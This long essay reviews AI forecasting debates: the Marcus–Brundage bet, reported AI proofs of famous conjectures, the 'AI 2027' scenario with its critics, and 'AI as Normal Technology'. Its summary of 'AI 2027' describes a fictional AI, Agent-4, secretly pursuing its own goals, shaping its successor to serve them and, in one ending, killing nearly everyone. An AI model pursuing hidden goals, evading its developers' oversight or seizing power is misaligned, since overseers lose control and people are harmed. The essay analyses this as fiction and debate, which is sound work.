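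In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. Claude is the named author of a paper dated 10 August on the zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis (Claude 2026). According to the paper, Claude produced and verified the argument, while Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then studied the result and placed it in context. Anthropic described the result as an unintended by-product of a request to try the Riemann hypothesis.

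In September, OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. De Toffoli and Duede report that a heated dispute followed over how much of the work human mathematicians had done. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution in November.

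OpenAI's October release is the best evidence for autonomy. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that the release contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science about how closely efficient programs can approximate the best answers to many optimization problems. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

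*Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) objected that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure, the design of its system or its failure rate. Marcus thought the system might be a real step toward AGI, or might depend entirely on Lean and have "no generality whatsoever". His objections to the missing details are reasonable for a scientific report but matter less to the bet. A high failure rate would disqualify a discovery only if the failed attempts raised the cost far above the $1 million guideline.

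The Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence for importance. It concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and let Li(x) be a standard estimate of that number. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for some constant C and every x from 2 upward,

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x.

The estimate is never off by much more than the square root of x. Mathematicians had tried to prove this since 1859.

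Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same output. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics. Several checkers, some written by third parties in different programming languages, then accepted the proof itself.

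Alpöge's account of who did what, which Mowshowitz reproduces at length, supports both sides. Alpöge thought of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the search toward a realistic setting that resembled it. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He wrote that one of Claude's suggestions, about how many times to repeat a certain transformation, was enough to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and that there were tens of such moments.

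Marcus has the better case on human involvement. Alpöge chose the direction, and his guidance was more than "little" involvement in any ordinary sense. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, so one person's work would fit within the 10 person-weeks the terms allow for making a system work. But the terms still require the discovery itself to come with little or no human help.

It is also debatable whether the proof is of Nobel caliber, partly because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The judges could reasonably treat the field's highest honors as equivalent, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would deserve any of them. It is harder to establish that the proof is "scientific" and "paradigm-shifting." Marcus compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that generalized to little else. He noted that the proof runs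 to 250,000 pages and that nobody has yet drawn a general lesson from it. De Toffoli and Duede go further, arguing that a proof should give people insight they can share.

The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, took the opposite view. He thought people would remember the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the most difficult mental endeavor. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected the proof to stand but thought that extracting its ideas would take years. The panel has to rule soon after the end of 2027, so it may have to decide before anyone knows whether those ideas changed mathematics.

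Brundage needs one result that is both important enough and produced with little human guidance. The Riemann proof is important enough but had too much guidance, and most of the October results had little guidance but are less important. The Unique Games proof may come closest, and it could pass if the panel accepts mathematics as science and doesn't require a discovery about the physical world. The bet rules out systems designed for a single problem, such as AlphaFold, whose makers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for predicting the shapes of proteins. One of the bet's first readers had thought a specialized system like that might satisfy the task.

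### The position with a year to go

If the book and screenplay tasks remain out of reach, Brundage has to win all eight of the others. If each had a 90% chance of success and the results were independent, he would win the bet with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Even at 95% per task, his chance would be only 66%. The results are not independent, because a panel that reads one task generously will probably read the others the same way. His chance is therefore higher than these figures, but 91% is still hard to reach.

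However, thirteen months is a long time at the present pace. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before Alpöge's announcement they expected one around 2035. They could be as wrong about novels. But Marcus could repeat his point about machine-checked work, since no program can check whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer.

*2025 in AI predictions* lists Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He later marked it correct in his predictions for 2026, adding that perhaps no system had solved any. On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of them. He was responding to Musk's new forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which, if correct, would settle all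 ten tasks in Brundage's favor. Marcus offered Musk another $1 million bet and again got no reply.

His count was already too low for novels, and two days later Anthropic announced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He also counted tasks that AI had solved, while under the bet a task only has to be feasible at modest cost. Brundage does not seem to have published his own score in 2026.

Marcus and Brundage named no judges in the published terms, and neither appears to have announced any since. Marcus has said only that he is not a judge. Because the results of so many tasks depend on how strictly the judges interpret them, the choice of judges may affect the outcome as much as what AI does in 2027.

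## "AI 2027" and its critics, from April 2025

On 3 April 2025, three months after Marcus and Brundage signed their bet, Kokotajlo, Alexander, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a scenario that sets out the next few years of AI almost month by month. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. US Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor published their rival account, "AI as Normal Technology", the same month.

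### The scenario

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the race to AGI. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can do AI research, so that each system helps build a better one, which then does the research faster. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

| System | Date in the story | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Good at many things but "great at helping with AI research" |
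| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Keeps learning, so its training never really ends |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Does the coding work of AI research better and more cheaply than the best human engineers |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Beats any human at AI research; 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people |
| Agent-5 | Around the end of 2027 | Far exceeds the best humans in every field |

"AI 2027" uses the term "superhuman coder" for the milestone that Agent-3 reaches. Most of the argument about dates concerns this milestone, because everything later in the story depends on it.

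OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is pursuing its own goals, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. The story splits here. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is only months behind. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals, governments hand over more and more power, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 out of its shared memory, and OpenBrain builds more transparent systems that it can control. This leaves a few people with enormous power.

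Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, asked why Agent-4 would let itself be caught, since it could see the investigation coming. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at company politics, and said readers could treat the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

The five wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, according to the *AI 2027* PDF. This produces a chain of likely steps, which is different from a forecast of when the last step will happen. In November 2025 they added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians, the dates by which they gave the event a 50% chance of happening, were later.

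A hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029. The AI Futures Project gave a reason for such a gap between the two dates. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance, none of them belongs in a story made of likely steps. But any of them could delay AI, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

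### Marcus's objections

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus welcomed what he took to be the aim of "AI 2027", to frighten people into action, but he thought the result was a thriller made to look like science.

Marcus mainly complained that "AI 2027" never shows how OpenBrain gets from one agent to the next. Agent-2 improves because datacenters full of its copies produce synthetic data, which is training material made by AI. Marcus accepted that this had worked well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. He saw no way to do it for a question such as what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones. Developers had also used synthetic data for driverless cars for nearly a decade without solving the problem. Agent-3 depends on breakthroughs in "neuralese recurrence" and "iterated distillation and amplification", which reminded Marcus of the "positronic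 brain" in *Star Trek*.

Marcus was too quick to dismiss the terms "neuralese recurrence" and "iterated distillation and amplification," because both describe real lines of research. Neuralese recurrence means that a model passes its internal signals back to itself, which can carry more information than written notes. In iterated distillation and amplification, developers give a model extra time or many copies of itself so that it finds better answers, train a new model to give those answers immediately, and repeat. A loop of this kind took Go programs past the best human players. But Marcus's underlying objection still stands, because Go has a clear winner and "AI 2027" did not show that the loop would work where nobody can score the result.

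Marcus also called it "inexcusable" that a team of forecasters had ignored the field's history of broken promises. In 2012, people heard that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017, but by 2025 such cars operated in only about ten of the world's 20,000 cities. In 2018, Google announced Duplex, a system for making phone calls for users, but it still had not fully materialized by 2025.

This record is a good reason to discount companies' promises, but it has been a poor guide to AI progress since Marcus wrote. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The public, AI experts and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, all expected too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took six to 18.

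Finally, Marcus argued that the scenario would speed up the race its authors wanted to slow. He said that stories about imminent AGI serve as "marketing materials" for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money on the belief that AGI is near. He also argued that a plot about beating China encourages hawks in both countries. He would have preferred an international research effort like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

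Marcus offered no evidence that the scenario had influenced any investment, and such evidence would be hard to find. The AI Futures Project had noted in reply to another critic that Safe Superintelligence, a startup that had never made a product, was already worth $30 billion. That supports Marcus's claim that investors pay for the prospect of superintelligence, but it also suggests that they did not need *AI 2027* to persuade them.

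### Eight steps at 5% each

Marcus thought that the story's vividness made readers overrate its probability. To show how unlikely it was, he supposed that it needed eight things to happen, gave each a 5% chance, and multiplied:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004,

or about 4 in 100 billion. He concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

The answer depends almost entirely on the 5%, which he made up. He called it generous, but he gave no reason for it and did not list the eight steps. At 80% per step, the result is

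0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%, which is more than four billion times as high.

Marcus also assumed, as he acknowledged, that the steps are independent. They are not, because an AI that was very good at AI research would make most of the later breakthroughs more likely. If the first step has a 50% chance and each of the other seven has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight happening is about 35%.

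The larger problem is that Marcus calculated the chance of one exact story, but the dispute is about a broader outcome. That outcome could be likely even if every exact story about it is unlikely. OpenBrain's real counterparts could reach superintelligence without neuralese, or in 2029, and people could lose control of it without a bioweapon. To estimate the risk, Marcus would have had to add up the chances of all the ways it could happen.

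Marcus is still partly right, because even at 80% per step, the full story is about five times as likely to fail as to come true. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They described Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, and many people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The scenario's presidential briefings and monthly dates likewise make the story more convincing but less probable.

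He was also right that a delay at any step pushes back everything that depends on it. He found support for later dates in the timelines appendix to "AI 2027", which showed three forecasts for the superhuman coder. Only one gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, and all three included the possibility that it would take far longer. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which made one of the three, expected the milestone to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

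### The curve in the timelines model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of that appendix and the code behind it. The code drew on work by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and finds how long a task can be before an AI's success rate falls below a set level. An "80% time horizon" of 15 minutes means the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 15 minutes.

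The forecasters started with a horizon of 15 minutes and assumed that it would first double in 4.5 months. They gave about 40% of their probability to an exponential curve, on which every doubling takes equally long. Another 40% went to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, the time needed for n doublings, in months, is

4.5 + 4.5(0.9) + 4.5(0.9)² + … = 45(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

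Ten doublings turn 15 minutes into 256 hours, or about a month and a half of full-time work, which was roughly one forecaster's threshold for a superhuman coder. They take 29 months on this curve, compared with 45 on the exponential one. But 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero as n grows, so any number of doublings takes less than 45 months. At 45 months the horizon becomes infinite, and after that the formula's results are meaningless.

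Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already shown how little the starting point matters by changing the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's median date for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035, and its most likely date was still in 2026. Johnson joked that, under the model, even a sloth with an abacus would reach AGI within a few years. The AI Futures Project replied that the superexponential trend was "a real possibility", but admitted that it had implemented the trend in a "quick-and-dirty way".

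As titotal granted, a formula can break down at extreme values and still work over a short range. But the forecasters would then need good evidence for this particular curve, and titotal thought they had very little. For example, the forecasters had argued that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be easier than going from one-hour to one-week tasks, because a longer project needs few extra skills. But titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer of year-long projects.

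METR's 11 data points were too few to settle the matter. To show this, titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to them. Both matched the past data about equally well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

The code also included a second source of acceleration, a boost to research from AI on the way to the superhuman coder, and applied it even to the "exponential" curve. When titotal ran the calculation backward, the result implied that AI had already sped up progress since 2022 by much more than the 3% to 30% that one of the forecasters had estimated.

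The authors preferred another method, "benchmarks and gaps", which starts from the date when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and adds time for the gap between the test and real work. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the code never used it. The forecasters had entered their own dates, which differed noticeably from the curve's. Lifland said the curve had "informed" their dates.

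A graph on the website also showed one model's horizon as 30 minutes instead of 15, and the graph didn't come from the forecasting model.

Lifland checked a draft of the critique for errors. He agreed that the graph did not represent the model, promised to correct the write-up and withdrew one argument for the superexponential curve. A new version of the model treated the 10% figure as uncertain instead of fixed. Lifland still disagreed with titotal about method.

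Because of these faults, the model gave little support to any particular date for superhuman coders. Its answer came mostly from assumptions that the data could not check. The faults are not evidence that superhuman coders are far away. Lifland had partly allowed for such problems by putting his own median at 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including that different views about the curve lead to vastly different predictions. By then they gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

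### Newman's bottlenecks and Greenblatt's reply

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, questioned the scenario's account of what happens after the superhuman coder. "AI 2027" estimated that human researchers without AI's help would need about a hundred years to get from there to superintelligence, but in the scenario it takes about a year. Newman read this as requiring a 250-fold speed-up.

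He invoked Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that the slowest part of a process limits how much the rest can help. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the remainder stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Suppose AI makes 90% of research 250 times as fast and leaves 10% unchanged. The whole is then only about 9.7 times as fast, so a century of research takes about ten years. For an overall speed-up of 250, the unchanged part must be less than 0.4% of the work. Newman thought it very unlikely that research had no bottleneck of that size.

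Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered with a thought experiment about pure mathematics, which needs no laboratory. He expected that a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast as normal, would speed up progress by more than 1,000 times, because they could do every task that human mathematicians do. He argued that the same would hold for AI research once AI was better than the best humans at all of it, because no task would have to wait for slower humans.

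AI research also needs computing power for experiments, which copies of researchers cannot supply, and Greenblatt thought Newman should have based his argument on that. Greenblatt estimated that the median employee at an AI company gets about a tenth as much out of the same computing power as the best employee. If an AI's ability exceeded the best employee's by twice the gap between the best and the median, it might get 100 times as much out of that computing power as the best employee. But nobody knows whether the pattern continues beyond human ability, and Greenblatt thought computing bottlenecks could be very important.

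Alexander gave a more modest answer on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *AI 2027* page. The team had asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. He expected these small gains to compound and produce superintelligence in about a year.

Greenblatt's reply answers the claim that some tasks will always need people, but it assumes an AI that already beats the best researchers. It doesn't show how quickly AI will get there, and even a very intelligent AI has to wait for a training run to finish. The AI 2027 team later found that it had overlooked this kind of delay in its own newer model, which until August 2026 assumed that an AI could benefit from a better algorithm without being retrained. Correcting this made very fast takeoffs less likely, and the team warned that it might have missed similar things.

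New evidence has narrowed the disagreement a little. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which is still far below a 250-fold speedup. Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, which hold that extra research labor achieves almost nothing without extra computing. It does not rule out a limit that takes effect later, which he had always considered more plausible.

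### The bets with Basch and Kulveit

The authors invited skeptics to bet against them and had confirmed two bets by late April 2025. Most of the other offers amounted to bets on whether AI would improve explosively in 2027 or 2028, and the authors did not want to make the same bet repeatedly.

Diego Basch, a software entrepreneur, bet the "AI 2027" team $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, will judge. The median forecast from the team's model was December 2028, so the bet was almost exactly fair by that model. Lifland's own median was 2030, and by that forecast his side was more likely to lose.

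The bet is one of the more relevant wagers between the two camps because it tests the milestone that titotal and the forecasters argued about. But Rauch may not be able to see the evidence, since a real company could keep its best systems internal, as OpenBrain does in the scenario. A win for the authors also would not answer Newman's objection, because he doubted the step from coding to superintelligence.

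Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post about the years up to 2026. The deadline is April 2028. The possible judges are Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, the AI researcher Daniel Eth and the three best AI systems at the time.

The stakes are unclear. According to the announcement, the authors get $800 if the new scenario is at least as accurate, and Kulveit gets $100 if it isn't. On those terms, Kulveit is risking $800 to win $100 and would need to be about 89% sure of winning to break even. But the announcement also includes a joke that "offering 8:1 odds here is criminal" and that the authors were practically giving Kulveit money. That makes more sense if the authors were risking the $800, in which case he would need to be only about 11% sure. No other published account seems to settle the question.

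A win for Kulveit would do little to support the skeptics, because Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote both forecasts and both predicted rapid progress. The judges will also have to compare a loose sketch of five years with a scenario full of exact numbers, which could be slightly wrong in many more places.

### How the claims for 2025 and 2026 fared

Early outside checks were favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, found the predictions for mid-2025 about one month late and noted that these were the easiest to verify. The AI Futures Project published its own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February 2026 and updated it in August. The table combines results from both.

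| Claim in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| By mid-2025, AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | The best score was 74.5% |
| By late 2025, the leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI was earning about $20 billion |
| In June 2025, the leading company is worth $500 billion | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| In late 2025, the leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
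| By mid-2026, China merges its AI projects | It apparently had not by August 2026 |
| By mid-2026, Chinese models are about six months behind | About four months on one index; the authors thought the true gap was larger |
| By mid-2026, the leader is secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled staff | The authors judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were not |

Max Harms, who liked most of the scenario, foresaw two of these misses. In April 2025 he argued against it that several companies would be in a close race and that China would not need to "wake up" to the competition.

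In February 2026 the authors estimated that progress on measurable claims was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. By August they put it at 70% to 90%. Both figures depend on their choice of method. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August they dropped several older predictions, including one for a programming score that AI had clearly missed, so some of the apparent increase may come from that change.

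They acknowledged that their largest remaining error concerned public opinion, because a survey they had chosen showed no rise in concern about AI. They also found that they had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers when the story began. METR's measurements had advanced at 66% of the speed shown in the graph that titotal had criticized, but at 104% of the speed of a typical run of the actual model in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027.

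If events are moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, "AI 2027" is a respectable forecast by the standards of this field, especially since Todd found that most people had underestimated the pace. But its early claims were also its least dramatic. Accurate predictions of revenue and test scores are little evidence of whether an AI will deceive its makers, and none of the claims for 2025 and 2026 tested the part of the story that frightened readers.

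Marcus forecast only a small chance that reliable agents would "truly advance AI research" by the end of 2025, and the authors' grading mostly supports his forecast. They judged that AI had become a real help with programming but contributed less to the rest of AI research. They pointed out that they had never said Agent-1 would be great at all AI research.

Marcus was right about the deadline but wrong about what would come next. He expected systems like Agent-1 to remain in the "just a demo, still being debugged" stage for years. But by September 2025, four months after he wrote, Anthropic's Claude Code was already bringing in more than $500 million a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR report as saying that AI has been substantially speeding up Anthropic's research since October 2025.

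### The authors' changing timelines

The authors' forecasts have moved back and forth since publication. Their timelines lengthened during 2025, and the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that this and other reports contained substantial errors.

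By then they were forecasting a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder". A company reaches it when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030, citing rising revenue, the scenario's record so far, and company researchers who kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work. The August update made only small changes.

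METR's report then changed their minds within days. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. That put this speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

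If they are right, Basch will probably lose his bet a year early. But the same update is a reason for caution about their models, because less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the news was urgent, and they acknowledged that the new modeling might contain errors. One of their simpler extrapolations, based on workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, gave mid-2028 instead of 2027.

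Mowshowitz, who shares their fears, was less sure, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought the forecasters should have revised their estimates months earlier, since the companies had been describing the acceleration all along.

Marcus had written that the scenario underestimated the time left to prepare for general intelligence "by years if not decades". A delay of decades now looks much too long for the automation of AI research, though a few years is still possible. The scenario's first hard date, March 2027, is close. That is when its fictional AI, Agent-3, becomes a superhuman coder.

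## "AI as Normal Technology" against "AI 2027", 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, appeared about two weeks after "AI 2027". The timing was a coincidence, but readers soon treated the two works as opposites. Narayanan and Kokotajlo had already argued about the subject in an Undark podcast episode, *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, in November 2024.

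Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. Both changed society profoundly, but over decades, and people stayed in charge of them. They use the phrase "AI as normal technology" to describe today's AI, predict how it will behave in the foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They call this their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it.

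### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganize and governments to change laws. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, use software as an example. Language models are the invention and AI code editors are the product. Early adopters use the editors to make simple apps, and the industry later adapts by offering extremely personalized software.

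Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden advance in AI models need not change the economy suddenly. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

The figures on AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay come from an August 2024 study. It found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week for the average worker. The study estimated that this raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it.

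The same study found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which only 20% of adults had adopted within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the comparison was unfair because computers were expensive and the figures did not include how many hours people used each technology.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes can seriously hurt people. In such work, users need evidence that a system is safe, and regulators often demand it. A model that passes a professional exam can still be too unreliable to use in that profession.

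### Power, control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think "intelligence" is too vague a word for discussing AI's dangers. They prefer to ask about power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful because of their knowledge and tools.

On this view, what an AI can do is separate from what people let it control. A bank could use a very capable system to look for fraud without letting it move any money. Risk writers tend to assume that a capable AI will gain power, so they concentrate on aligning it with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, and want to stop AI from using them to gain power.

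"AI as Normal Technology" lists many ways to control AI, such as audits, constant monitoring and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. Another is the computer-security rule of "least privilege", which gives each program only the access its task requires. The paper predicts that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work. It also predicts that market forces will help, and points out that Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which were more reckless. Waymo had the best safety record of the four self-driving car companies the paper compares.

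Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from unforeseeable shocks. Governments could protect the free press, require companies to report incidents, and help network defenders use AI. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because if everyone depends on the same few models, a flaw in one exposes users everywhere, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

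They admit that some of these policies conflict with protection against superintelligence. Releasing models for anyone to download prevents a few companies from controlling AI, but it could also make a dangerous AI impossible to contain. They cautiously recommend such releases and advise governments to be ready to change course.

### Hospital software and doctors' chatbots

In the summer of 2025, Alexander and his colleagues responded with the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They disputed six claims, but thought a further disagreement, over whether AI would soon start improving itself, mattered more than any of them. They expected this to happen within two to ten years, which would overturn most calculations about what AI could not do.

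Narayanan and Kapoor began by arguing that AI is adopted slowly. They had studied about 50 uses of software that predicts people's futures, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Their main example of what goes wrong with complex models was a tool made by the hospital software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. The model had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help detect a case before the doctor does.

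Alexander and his colleagues answered that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked only at the most cautious. A hospital has to hold meetings, buy the sepsis tool, install it and train its staff, while a doctor can just open a chatbot. They cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. They also noted that an untested update had recently led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler", yet millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

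Narayanan and Kapoor later replied by citing an American Medical Association survey, which also found that most doctors used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Given the large gap between 76% and 12%, the two surveys probably measured different things. Asking for a second opinion can also be safe, because an unreliable chatbot may still catch a mistake, and the doctor makes the decision.

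The reply's point about who needs to adopt AI is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. In "AI 2027", the important users are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know their own products, so few of the delays that slow adoption in hospitals apply to them. A survey of government employees found that 51% used AI at least several times a week. The Defense Department had also just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, more than a year earlier than the scenario predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor had explicitly left military AI out of their essay, which also weakens their case that countries can avoid an arms race.

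### Learner drivers, tree shrews and forecasters

The second dispute was about what limits the speed of AI progress. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because every round put people at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn from real-world experience that is risky or expensive to gather, including in drug trials and economic policy.

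The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. It argued that self-driving cars took decades because present AI learns too little from each example, which could improve. In the comments, a reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles objected that students steer correctly into a corner without instruction or realizing what their hands are doing. People may therefore start with abilities that evolved for other purposes, so their training includes more than 20 hours of driving.

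The reader's objection weakens the comparison but does not show that the speed limit holds, because an AI could also bring skills from earlier training. Some delays would remain however well AI learned. A better learner might need fewer patients in a drug trial, but measuring five-year survival would still take five years.

Third, Alexander and his colleagues disputed the claim that superintelligence is a muddled idea. They cited a half-joking 2017 paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues used the same arguments to conclude that no machine can be larger than a person. Size could mean height, weight or volume, and these can give different answers, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew, even if nobody can say whether he was more intelligent than Einstein.

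In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether AI would outperform people who have AI tools of their own. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that much of politics is unpredictable and that good forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted.

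The AI Futures Project saw no reason why forecasting ability should be limited to the present human level. Philip Tetlock's best forecasters had beaten the earlier experts, and Metaculus then found ways to combine forecasts that beat individual forecasters. But the project conceded that forecasting might be close to its limit. The motorcycle teacher added that running records also keep falling, but by smaller and smaller margins, so a long series of new champions does not show that performance can improve indefinitely.

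Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that they had never meant that forecasting has a fixed limit. They said better polls would improve everyone's forecasts, and AI would help human forecasters too. They meant that computing speed does not give machines the decisive advantage in forecasting that it gives them in chess. They had already conceded that a chess player working with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves. A fair test of their prediction would therefore be whether a team of forecasters using AI still improves on its answers or would do just as well to copy them.

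### Spies, asteroids and antibiotics

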